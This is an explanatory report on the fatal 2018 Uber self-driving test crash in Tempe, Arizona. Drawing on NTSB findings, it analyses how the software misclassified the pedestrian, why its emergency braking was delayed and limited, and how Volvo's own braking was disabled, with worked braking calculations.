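# The 2018 Uber self-driving crash in Tempe: technical, human and organizational causes

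## The crash, the investigation and the three ages of safety

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat; her job was to watch the road and take over when the computer failed. Herzberg's death was the first to involve an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023). In 2016, a driver had died in Florida when his Tesla, which had some self-driving features and was running on its Autopilot system, hit a semitrailer.

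The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. It found problems in the software's design, in how Vasquez watched the road and in how Uber managed risk. Most details of the night come from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which names neither woman. Hutchinson and Cook (2018), in *Woman killed by self-driving Uber car identified, as company suspends testing*, reported the day after the crash that police had identified Herzberg.

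### The night of March 18, 2018

Vasquez began her shift at 7:30 p.m. and inspected her car, a 2017 Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle, before setting off. Uber had fitted it with sensors and its own driving software, and had removed the third row of seats to make room for computers. The car reached public roads at about 9:19 p.m. and followed a fixed 11.2-mile test loop that included downtown Tempe. Uber's fleet had driven this loop about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the computer driving.

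Vasquez was on her second lap of the evening when the crash happened. A little over 19 minutes before it, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging. She took the wheel three seconds later, noted the event on a tablet mounted in the dashboard, and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. The NTSB found that the computer then drove without a break until the last instant before the impact.

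Shortly before 10 p.m. the car was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. It passed under a highway overpass and came out of a long curve onto a short straight. The road was dry and the streetlights were on. The northbound side here has two through lanes and a bicycle lane, and it widens to add two left-turn lanes, so a pedestrian has to cross 51 feet of pavement.

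Herzberg was crossing from the landscaped median, which was about 71 feet wide. An X-shaped pattern of red brick in the median looked like a footpath, although four signs there prohibited crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, at Curry Road. The NTSB could not establish how she had reached the median. She walked east, toward the car's lane, with the bicycle at her left side.

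The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her from then on without ever classifying her as a pedestrian or correctly predicting her path. The car lost some speed in the final seconds, but only because its route called for a right turn at Curry Road. Vasquez was looking down toward the bottom of the center console. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer left 0.02 seconds before it. The front of the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

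Herzberg died at the scene, according to the NTSB, though early news coverage, including KQED's, reported that she died in a hospital. Vasquez was unhurt. Police arrived at 10:04 p.m., four minutes after the emergency call, and a fire crew followed at 10:08.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. On March 26 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had the state suspend the company's permission to test there, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

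### The people and organizations involved

The official record contains little about Herzberg. Tempe's fire department told investigators that she had no home address, and the NTSB could learn nothing about her activities in the hours before the crash. Meyer (2019), in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*, reported that Uber had reached a settlement with her family and would face no criminal liability.

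Vasquez, the safety driver ("vehicle operator" in the NTSB's terminology), was 44 and had worked for Uber since June 2017. She had completed a three-week training program, had no reprimands on file, and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Arizona prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in July 2023, NHPR reported, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

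She worked for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division that built and tested the driving system. Uber set it up in 2015 with headquarters in Pittsburgh, and by 2018 it had more than 1,000 staff in five locations. The Tempe center tested the system and collected data to improve it. According to the NTSB, the center kept 40 cars of the same Volvo model and employed 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. Each car carried two people during tests until the autumn of 2017, and one after that.

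Volvo built the XC90 with its own collision-avoidance functions, including automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes by itself to prevent or soften a collision. These functions were active when a person drove the car but not when ATG's system did.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states regulate how companies and individuals operate them on the road. When ATG started testing in Arizona, the rule in force was an executive order from August 2015. It allowed automated vehicles on public roads with or without anyone inside, as long as a person could direct the vehicle if necessary. It did not instruct the Arizona Department of Transportation to require companies to apply before testing.

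### What the NTSB may and may not decide

Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant events in other modes of transport, including highways. The NTSB determines a "probable cause" for each case, usually with contributing factors, and issues recommendations to prevent a recurrence.

Federal rules define NTSB investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties," and the agency does not assign fault or legal liability. A statute bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the same accident. According to a 2012 NTSB presentation, the FBI can take over an investigation if the accident may have resulted from an intentional criminal act. The Tempe prosecution was for negligence, and the county brought it separately. So when the NTSB names a person's conduct as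 the probable cause of a crash, as it did with Vasquez's, it is judging how the crash happened, and a court must still decide guilt or compensation for itself.

The agency is also not a regulator. Recipients of its recommendations have no duty to carry them out, according to another NTSB presentation. The Tempe investigation produced six recommendations, addressed to NHTSA, the state of Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and ATG. The NTSB (2019) wrote in its December 2019 recommendation letter to NHTSA that it would "appreciate" a response within 90 days.

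The NTSB gathers evidence with the help of outside organizations that have relevant technical knowledge, which it calls parties. In this case they were two Volvo companies, ATG and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties may not send lawyers. They check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose findings, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. This arrangement bears on how far to trust the record, because ATG and the Arizona department helped to establish the facts in an investigation that listed their own shortcomings among the contributing factors.

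ATG also supplied the data on what its software did, including a playback of the sensor record. Investigators could check some of this independently, and the car's speed and movements matched the data stored in Volvo's own control modules. Those modules did not record how ATG's software had classified Herzberg, so that part of the account depends on ATG's data. There is no sign that the data were wrong, and they reflect poorly on the company.

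### Automated driving and the safety driver

People use "self-driving" for two kinds of technology. A driver assistance system may keep the car in its lane, hold a distance from the car ahead, or brake in an emergency, but a human is still driving and remains responsible at every moment for noticing hazards and responding to them. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, though perhaps only on certain roads or in certain weather.

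The standards body SAE International grades vehicles from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS). At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system signals. The NTSB judged that ATG was aiming for Level 4, at which the car needs no human backup under the conditions it is designed for. Volvo's emergency braking was driver assistance, so the car in Tempe had both driver assistance and an ADS.

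ATG's system could drive only on routes the company had mapped in advance. Staff first drove a sensor-equipped car along the route manually, and ATG turned the recording into a detailed map of lane markings, curbs, traffic signals and buildings. ATG also limited testing in the Tempe area to speeds of 45 mph or less, kept it off highways, and ruled out heavy rain and snow. It did not restrict driving at night.

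Three kinds of sensor then supplied the system with a picture of whatever was not on the map:

- Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and works out the distance to an object from the time the reflection takes to return. The car had one unit, on the roof, with a range of over 100 meters in every direction.

- Radar does the same with radio waves. Eight units around the car alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 meters and a wider one reaching 65.

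- Eleven cameras covered the full circle around the car. The forward camera also read traffic lights and signs.

At 45 mph a car covers about 20 meters a second, so 100 meters of lidar range gives roughly five seconds of warning. Darkness should make little difference, because lidar provides its own light. Soon after the crash, IEEE Spectrum's *Uber robocar kills pedestrian despite presence of safety driver* pointed out that one might have expected the car to detect a pedestrian as well at night as at noon, while a human driver could have had a harder time in the dark.

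The software combined the readings from all the sensors and gave each detected object a classification, such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. It used the classification and the object's earlier positions to estimate where the object would go next. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

A system still under development will get some of this wrong. The NTSB regards such errors as a normal part of developing any technology, but automated driving differs because some of its development happens on public roads, among people who have no part in the test. The agency therefore holds that developers must anticipate failures and put several layers of protection around the system, so that a single mistake does not injure anyone.

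The safety driver was one of those layers, and the one ATG relied on first in an emergency. ATG's procedures required her to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, and report unusual events through the tablet. She could take control immediately by steering, braking or accelerating, or by pushing a red knob on the center console.

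A Level 4 system is meant to drive without anyone watching it, but testing one safely depends on someone watching it all the time, including through long stretches when it drives well.

### The three ages of safety

Safety researchers often divide the history of their field into three ages, a scheme Hollnagel (2010) credits to Hale and Hovden's 1998 work. In the age of technology, engineers traced accidents to faulty equipment and responded by improving it. In the age of human factors, attention widened to include the people who operate the equipment. *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, an account by Australia's radiation safety regulator, ARPANSA, dates this shift to the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the age of safety management, attention widened again to include the organization and how it handles risk.

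The NTSB's findings on Tempe cover the software, the safety driver and the company, so this one crash involved causes from all three ages of safety. That mix may be typical of accidents with AI systems, or it may reflect an early stage of one technology, when the software was immature and the company had only begun to learn how to test it. Do the technical, human and organizational causes of AI incidents occur together, or does each kind give way to the next over time?

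## How the software misread the pedestrian

The sensors on ATG's test car first detected Elaine Herzberg when she was about 350 feet ahead. For most of the remaining 5.6 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel up the lane next to the car's. The car would not have hit her under either prediction, so it did not brake for her.

### From detection to motion plan

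ATG's software started from a motion plan, a plan of speed and steering that followed the mapped route, and revised it continually to avoid whatever the sensors detected. Simplified from the NTSB's description, the steps were:

1. Lidar, radar or a camera detects an object.

2. The software tracks the object, which means that it stores successive positions and calculates speed and direction from them. The stored positions are the object's tracking history.

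3. It classifies the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other," the class for anything unknown. In doing so it gives priority to some sensors over others and to recent readings over older ones.

4. It assigns the object a goal, meaning whatever an object of that class typically does in that place. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, gets the goal of driving along the lane with the traffic.

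5. It predicts several possible paths from the goal and the tracking history, and updates them with each new position.

6. If a predicted path crosses the car's own, it changes the motion plan, usually through a small adjustment of speed or steering.

When an object's classification changed, ATG's software stopped using its tracking history and treated the object as new. The NTSB gives no reason for this rule.

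The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other". It treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. The NTSB explained that the software could not determine the general direction of travel of an object it had not identified. This justification is a little odd, since a sensor can measure an object's motion without the object being identified.

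The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross the road, but only from observed speed and only if it had continually classified that person as a pedestrian.

### The record from 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact

The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's final report, which investigators built from ATG's sensor playback. Each entry applied until the next one. Radar produced the first classification, and lidar produced the rest.

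| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not on the car's path | First detection; radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Static; not on the car's path | New object for the lidar; no tracking history, no speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static; not on the car's path | Changed classification; no tracking history |
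| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car | Same classification; goal and tracking history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Static after each change, otherwise along the left through lane | No tracking history after each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static; not on the car's path | Changed classification; no tracking history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, next to the car | Same classification; goal and tracking history |
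| 1.5 | Other | Static; partly on the car's path | Unknown object; no tracking history, no goal |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane; fully on its path | Changed classification; no tracking history, but a goal |

When the software first detected Herzberg, she was about 10 feet out from the median curb. She had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before the impact, and by 1.5 seconds before it she was partly in the car's lane. The software then planned to steer around her to the right. It dropped that plan 0.3 seconds later, when it reclassified her as a bicycle and detected an emergency. At the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 meters from the point of impact, and its response depended on ATG's separate rules for emergency braking.

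The software never predicted that Herzberg would cross the road. Its last prediction did put her in front of the car, but apparently as a bicycle riding along the car's lane, because the software usually assigned that goal to a bicycle in a travel lane.

None of the classifications came from a camera. Herzberg becomes visible in the video from the system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact, so the software probably depended on radar and lidar for the first three and a half seconds.

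Older accounts give a simpler sequence. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, released in May 2018, the software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. A blog post from that time, *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, said an "unknown" classification was common when something was first detected at a distance. That seems fair for a first detection, but the fuller timeline shows the software returning to "other" several times as the car got closer, and once more 1.5 seconds before impact.

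### How a change of classification erased her speed

An example with invented numbers shows what the rule on tracking history did. Suppose the software detects a pedestrian as she steps into a lane, and again one second later, 1.4 meters farther across.

- If she has the same classification both times, the software can divide the distance by the time: 1.4 meters in 1 second is 1.4 meters per second, a normal walking pace. The through lanes on Mill Avenue are 13.6 feet wide, or about 4.1 meters. She has 2.7 meters of lane left, so she will step into the next lane in about two seconds.

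- If her classification changes at the second sighting, the software discards the first. It now has one position and nothing to compare it with, so it has no speed. It can assume that she is standing still, or it can fall back on the goal for her new class, which for a vehicle or a bicycle means moving along the lane. Both give a sideways speed of zero, and on both she never reaches the next lane.

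The pedestrian walks exactly the same way in both cases. A third sighting under the new classification would let the software estimate a speed again, but at this pace the pedestrian moves only 14 centimeters in a tenth of a second, which is not much to base a path on. If the classification changes once more, the software loses that estimate too.

This loss of history is the usual technical explanation of the crash. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a paper on responsibility for AI-based safety-critical systems, states that the system lost the information on the pedestrian's path each time it changed her classification, so it could not predict her path correctly. The timeline supports this at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, and during the second or so when the classification switched back and forth.

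But the software also made wrong predictions while the classification was stable. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, it continuously classified Herzberg as "other". Because it assumed that unknown objects stay put, it predicted a static path for that whole second, regardless of her tracking history.

From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software continuously classified her as a bicycle. Someone walking at the pace in the toy example would have moved 1.4 meters sideways in that time, and the software could use those positions. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, most likely because the goal assigned to her as a bicycle outweighed the evidence of sideways movement, though the NTSB does not report how the software weighed the two. The software had also discarded her earlier positions. If it had kept every lidar position since 5.2 seconds before impact, it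 would have started this interval with 2.7 seconds of her movement across the road, which might have been enough to override the goal.

The published rules account for most of the software's predictions, but not all of them. When the software reclassified Herzberg 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, it predicted a static path, but when it reclassified her at 1.2 seconds, it immediately assigned her a goal and predicted that she would move. The NTSB cautions that path prediction was complex and relied on many factors beyond those in the agency's timeline.

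### The missing classification and the missing goal

When the NTSB released its factual documents in November 2019, news coverage condensed all this into a statement about jaywalking. Beene and Levin (2019) wrote in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers." Daily Sabah's *Uber's self-driving software wasn't aware of jaywalkers* (2019) said the car failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was jaywalking. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still reproduces an account in which the car misclassified her because "it had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker."

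These accounts treat two shortcomings as one. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. ATG also had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, which left a gap in how it predicted their movements. The missing goal cannot explain the misclassification, because the software assigned goals only after it had classified an object.

The NTSB caused some of the confusion. Its *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the documents behind the news stories, states in one sentence that the system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her goal, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The final report has a nearly identical sentence. Taken literally, this means the system misclassified her because of where she was crossing.

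The NTSB's analysis lists three separate reasons the system predicted the wrong path for the pedestrian: it could not identify her as a pedestrian, it did not use her tracking history after changing her classification, and it had no jaywalking goal to assign her. The agency attributes the failure to identify her to the difficulty of the task, which it says is challenging for any automated driving system. It also says the system was able to identify pedestrians, and it mentions crosswalks only when discussing pedestrians' goals and paths.

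Some accounts of the crash include details that the record does not support. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, claims that the model used nearness to a crosswalk as a feature for classifying pedestrians. The NTSB describes no such feature, but it did not publish the full list of the classifier's features, so one cannot quite rule it out. Smart Cities Dive wrongly includes "pedestrian" among the classifications that the software alternated between.

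Judging by the published rules, the software's failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian did more harm in this crash than its lack of a jaywalking goal. If ATG had only added that goal, the predictions would have been the same, because the software would have assigned the goal only to pedestrians and it never classified Herzberg as one. If the software had instead classified her steadily as a pedestrian, still without a jaywalking goal, the NTSB says it might have predicted a path across the road from her observed speed. Nobody has published a test of this case.

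The missing goal was still a serious weakness. Without it, the software could anticipate a jaywalker only if it classified that person correctly and consistently, which it failed to do in Tempe. ATG knew its cars would encounter jaywalkers. It used motorized dummies to train its safety drivers for them, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Why the company tolerated this weakness is a question about how it managed risk.

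### ATG's simulation with later software

After the crash, ATG changed how its software predicts paths. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and it can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. ATG also changed how the car responds in an emergency.

When investigators asked what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 meters (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact. The software then predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started to brake more than four seconds before that moment, early enough to prevent the crash.

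If the result is right, the sensors supplied enough information to avoid the collision, and the older software used it poorly. But ATG ran the test itself, and the NTSB attributes the results to the company throughout. The test also covered only one event, which ATG's engineers had good reason to study closely, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle other pedestrians on other roads. In its analysis, the NTSB concluded only that some of the changes "could have directly affected the outcome."

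The simulation also cannot show which change mattered. The September version combined the new rules with "other changes" that the NTSB does not list. At least one of these changes must have improved recognition. Keeping the tracking history and adding a jaywalking goal both affect the predicted path, but neither would obviously lead the software to classify someone as a pedestrian instead of a vehicle. The improvement may have come from ATG's revisions to how the software combined its sensor readings, or from an unlisted change.

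ATG could have separated the effects by changing one thing at a time. The most informative run, which does not appear in the NTSB's reports, would have kept the old, unstable classifications and restored only the tracking history. If the software had then predicted the crossing in time, the rule that discarded the history would have been decisive, however the software classified Herzberg.

### Three senses of technical failure

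The Tempe crash was a technical failure in two senses. The software failed to recognize the pedestrian, and a design rule worked as written but gave a bad result. On the available evidence, the crash was not a technical failure in the sense of a broken part.

The NTSB initially found that all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages, and its final report found that the system had reported no sensor or system failures. A system can report only the faults it can detect in itself, so the lack of reported faults does not prove that nothing had failed. But ATG had recalibrated the sensors on schedule five days before the crash, the sensors detected Herzberg from 350 feet away, and ATG's later software apparently managed well with the same data.

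*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, places the problem closer to the sensors. It argues that the car had no robust strategy for resolving sensor inaccuracy and reaching a decision, and went back and forth over whether a pedestrian was in its path. The second claim does not match the timeline, which never lists "pedestrian" as a classification. The investigators also reported no error in measuring her position. The paper's broader point, that automated vehicles must be able to account for uncertainty in their information, is better supported. A classification that switches several times in about a second is a clear sign of uncertainty. ATG's software could have slowed the car as a precaution, but it only discarded what it had already recorded each time the classification switched.

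The software never classified the pedestrian correctly during the encounter, and its classification kept changing, which is a separate defect that engineers can test for. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which uses Tempe as a motivating case, proposes writing requirements such as stability as formal rules. One example rule requires the software to classify a new object within one second and keep that classification until the object disappears. ATG's software would have broken this rule no later than 4.2 seconds before the impact.

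According to the same paper, the usual measures for image classification score each frame separately, so they can miss this kind of instability. Software that classified Herzberg as a vehicle from start to finish would still satisfy the example rule. A looser version in the paper would catch that error because it requires the *proper* classification in at least four frames out of five.

ATG's engineers designed the software to discard an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed and to treat unknown objects as static. Checking the program against its specification would not have revealed these faults, because they were in the specification itself.

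The recognition error and the design rules together kept the software from predicting that Herzberg was crossing the road. If the software had recognized her promptly and consistently, it would not have discarded her tracking history or treated her as static. Even without identifying her as a person, it could have predicted that something was crossing the road if ATG had designed it to follow the movement of any object, whatever its class.

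This does not fit easily into the age of technology, with its focus on faulty equipment. If ATG had replaced every sensor on the car with an identical new one, the software would still have applied the same rules to Herzberg. People at the company had chosen those rules before the car left the garage that evening, so even the most technical part of the explanation has human and organizational causes.

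## The emergency braking that was switched off or held back

When ATG's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had two systems that could have braked hard for Elaine Herzberg. Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking was off, as it always was while the computer drove. ATG's own system was running, but it was programmed to delay hard braking for one second and then brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether.

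Some news coverage treated Volvo's and Uber's braking systems as one. Fortune (2018) reported that the self-driving system had detected Herzberg "but the car's automatic braking system was disabled." The wording probably comes from the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, which describes both systems in similar terms. It states that, under computer control, Volvo's functions "are disabled" and emergency braking maneuvers "are not enabled." The second statement came from Uber, which said the purpose was to reduce erratic behavior by the car. A reader could easily conclude that ATG's software could not brake hard for anything.

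The NTSB's final report agrees with the preliminary one about Volvo's AEB but gives a different account of ATG's system:

| | Preliminary report (2018) | Final report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognizes the emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| What counts as emergency braking | Deceleration above 6.5 m/s² | Deceleration above 7 m/s², or braking that builds up faster than 5 m/s³ |
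| ATG's response | Emergency braking not enabled | No braking for one second, then braking up to the limits if that would prevent the crash, otherwise a gradual slowdown |
| Alert to the safety driver | System not designed to give one | None at first; a sound when the slowdown begins, 0.2 seconds before impact |

The NTSB had warned in its preliminary report that it would supplement or correct the information. The later version is more credible because investigators had worked through ATG's data by then.

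### ATG's rules for an emergency

ATG capped its software's braking at a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), at which a car loses almost 16 mph every second. It also capped jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, at 5 meters per second cubed (m/s³), so the software needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its maximum. Tempe police determined that the car could brake harder than this on that stretch of road, decelerating at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s².

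The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and its final report describe the same procedure:

1. If braking within both limits was enough to avoid a collision, the software simply braked.

2. If avoiding the collision required more than either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and started action suppression. For one second it withheld braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the software gave her no alert.

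3. If the hazard was still there afterwards, and braking within the limits would now avoid it, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.

4. If braking within the limits would still not avoid the collision, the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. It did not brake at its maximum just to make the impact less severe.

Read literally, step 3 could hardly ever apply to a person who was actually in the car's path. An emergency was by definition a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve, and at 45 mph the car would be about 20 meters closer one second later. Braking within the limits could then be enough only if something had changed, for example if the pedestrian had moved out of the way or the hazard had turned out to be a false alarm.

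The rules also created an abrupt threshold. The recorded speeds imply that the car needed about 42 meters to stop within both limits, and it was that far from the point of impact roughly 2.2 seconds before the crash. If the software had detected the danger slightly before then, it could have braked to a stop without any suppression, but if it had detected the danger slightly after, it would have withheld braking for a second and then slowed the car gently.

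In Tempe the software recognized the danger one second after this threshold. The system suppressed braking from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded when the car was less than 4 meters from where it hit Herzberg. Vasquez had looked up before the alert, and she began to steer 0.18 seconds after it. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had started before she took the wheel.

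### The reasons for restricting the brakes

ATG told investigators that it introduced action suppression because of false alarms. Its immature software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to make extreme maneuvers in response. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason can be hit from behind.

This was a realistic worry, and cars already on sale had a milder form of the problem. *Reality check* (2018) describes road tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. Over 180 miles, a Tesla Model 3 using adaptive cruise control slowed unexpectedly 12 times, seven of them where tree shadows fell on the road. The slowing was mild and the testers did not consider it unsafe, but they thought more forceful braking could cause crashes in heavy traffic.

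According to the NTSB, ATG's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while under computer control between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The agency does not say whether abrupt braking by ATG's cars played a part. It also gives no false alarm rate for the old software, so outsiders cannot judge whether suppressing braking for a full second was proportionate.

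The risk of false alarms explains the one-second wait better than it explains the limit on braking afterward. ATG used that second to verify the hazard, and a hazard still present after it was more likely to be real. Yet the software then withheld hard braking unless it would avoid the collision completely. The NTSB records no separate reason for that rule.

Volvo's AEB was off for other reasons. Volvo had given ATG access to its driver assistance functions so that they would switch off automatically whenever ATG's system took over. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible.

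One problem was that Volvo's radar and ATG's radars operated on the same frequencies, and the companies saw a high likelihood that each system would misinterpret the other's signals. A second transmitter on the same frequency can drown out a radar's own echo or be mistaken for that echo. NHTSA's *Research & Evaluation*, a list of the agency's research reports, includes tests in which such interference observably affected the performance of two commercial radars and a forward collision warning system installed in a vehicle. The tests support the companies' claim that the problem was real, but NHTSA's summary does not give the size of the effect, and the tests do not show how badly Volvo's and ATG's units would have disturbed each other.

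The other problem was that Volvo had not designed the car's brake module to assign priority if Volvo's AEB and ATG's software both sent it braking commands, such as one for full braking and the other for a gentle slowdown.

### What the brakes could have done in 1.2 seconds

The figures below compare the effect of the one-second suppression with that of the limits on deceleration and jerk. They are simple calculations from the speeds in the NTSB's timeline. They ignore the delay before brakes take hold and treat Herzberg as if she were standing still at the point of impact.

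The car was traveling at 43.2 mph (19.3 meters per second) and was about 22.3 meters from the point of impact when the software recognized the emergency. Over the next second it slowed to 40.5 mph and covered about 18.7 meters, then traveled another 3.6 meters or so before the impact.

- *Full braking at 0.92 g.* The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration: 19.3² / (2 × 9.0) = 20.7 meters. The car stops about 1.6 meters short of her.

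- *An instant 7 m/s².* The car now needs 26.6 meters to stop, which is more than it has. Its speed after 22.3 meters is √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) = 7.8 meters per second, a little over 17 mph.

- *Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³.* After *t* seconds the deceleration is 5*t*, the car has lost 2.5*t*² of its speed, and it has traveled 19.3*t* − (5/6)*t*³ meters. It reaches 22.3 meters after 1.23 seconds, having lost only 3.8 meters per second, and hits her at about 35 mph. The deceleration has not even reached 7 m/s² by then.

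The table adds a case with the 20 m/s³ jerk limit that ATG adopted after the crash, and the car's actual speed.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once | Stops after about 21 meters |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| As recorded | 39 mph |

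On these figures, the limits mattered more than the suppression. If ATG had removed only the suppression, the software would have gone directly to the alert and the gradual slowdown, because full braking within the limits could not have prevented the crash. The alert would have sounded a second earlier, but IIHS puts a driver's best-case reaction time at about one second, which would have left Vasquez 0.2 seconds to brake. If ATG had also allowed braking to soften an impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The jerk limit accounts for most of the remaining difference, since raising it to 20 m/s³ would have taken another 12 mph off the impact speed.

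But suppression would have wasted much of the benefit of stronger braking. If ATG had lifted both braking limits and kept the one-second wait, full braking over the last 0.2 seconds would have slowed the car only to about 36 mph. Removing the wait but keeping the limits would also have made little difference.

Different assumptions could make these results better or worse. The full stop in the first row is the most sensitive to them. A brake delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.9 meters to the stopping distance, more than the whole margin, and if braking builds up to 0.92 g at 20 m/s³, the car still hits her at about 16 mph. But the car was already slowing at about 1.2 m/s² for its planned right turn. If ATG's braking had built up from that rate instead of from zero, the 35 mph in the table would fall to about 30.

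Herzberg was also walking from left to right across the front of the car. The damage was slightly toward the passenger side, so she had already crossed more than half of the car's width when it hit her. Braking that reached 7 m/s² instantly would have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds. At a normal walking pace she would have covered another 60 centimeters in that time, but it is not clear whether that would have been enough for the car to miss her.

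### Volvo's simulation and the track tests

Volvo's automatic emergency braking system, City Safety, would have recognized the danger earlier and had more time to respond. It warns the driver before it brakes, and the version in this car could detect pedestrians and cyclists.

For the NTSB's investigation, Volvo simulated how the system would have responded in Tempe. It used the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with walking speeds and crossing angles estimated from the video. In the simulation, the system detected her as a collision risk at 50 meters, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before.

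Volvo assumed that the driver did nothing. The car still missed the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

A warning alone might have helped. If it had sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, a driver who reacted in one second would have started braking about 28 meters from Herzberg, and a car braking fully from that speed stops in about 21 meters. A driver who was looking elsewhere could well have needed more than a second to react.

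The simulation warrants caution because Volvo was testing its own product with its own model, which assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The sensor assumption is especially important at night because City Safety needed both radar and camera to detect the pedestrian. In the simulation, both had detected her by 2.5 seconds before impact, but footage from ATG's forward camera shows her only from about two seconds before. Volvo's camera may have been better in the dark, but if it was not, both the warning and the braking could have come later than in the simulation.

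The car was also traveling at about the top speed the system was designed to handle. Volvo's stated range for avoiding or softening collisions with pedestrians went up to 43 mph, and the car was traveling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began. According to the NTSB, City Safety could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. A 30 mph reduction from 43 mph would leave the car at 13 mph, so the three simulated impacts at under 10 mph do not fit these figures well. The NTSB reports both without reconciling them.

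A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research center, is better evidence on some of these points because it used real sensors and was not run by Volvo. Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 at about the speed of the Tempe crash toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across the car's path. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. According to IIHS, the test took place in the dark. The NTSB does not report how many runs ended in a collision or the car's speed at impact.

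Other tests took place at lower speeds. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, found that a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, traveling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult dummy crossing the road. IIHS tested an XC90 at 35 mph and called it extremely capable of avoiding pedestrians. These results do not apply to every situation. IIHS's *2026 Volvo S90*, which covers later S90s rather than the XC90, reports that in a daytime test at 25 mph, the car slowed by 12 mph before hitting a child-sized dummy crossing the road.

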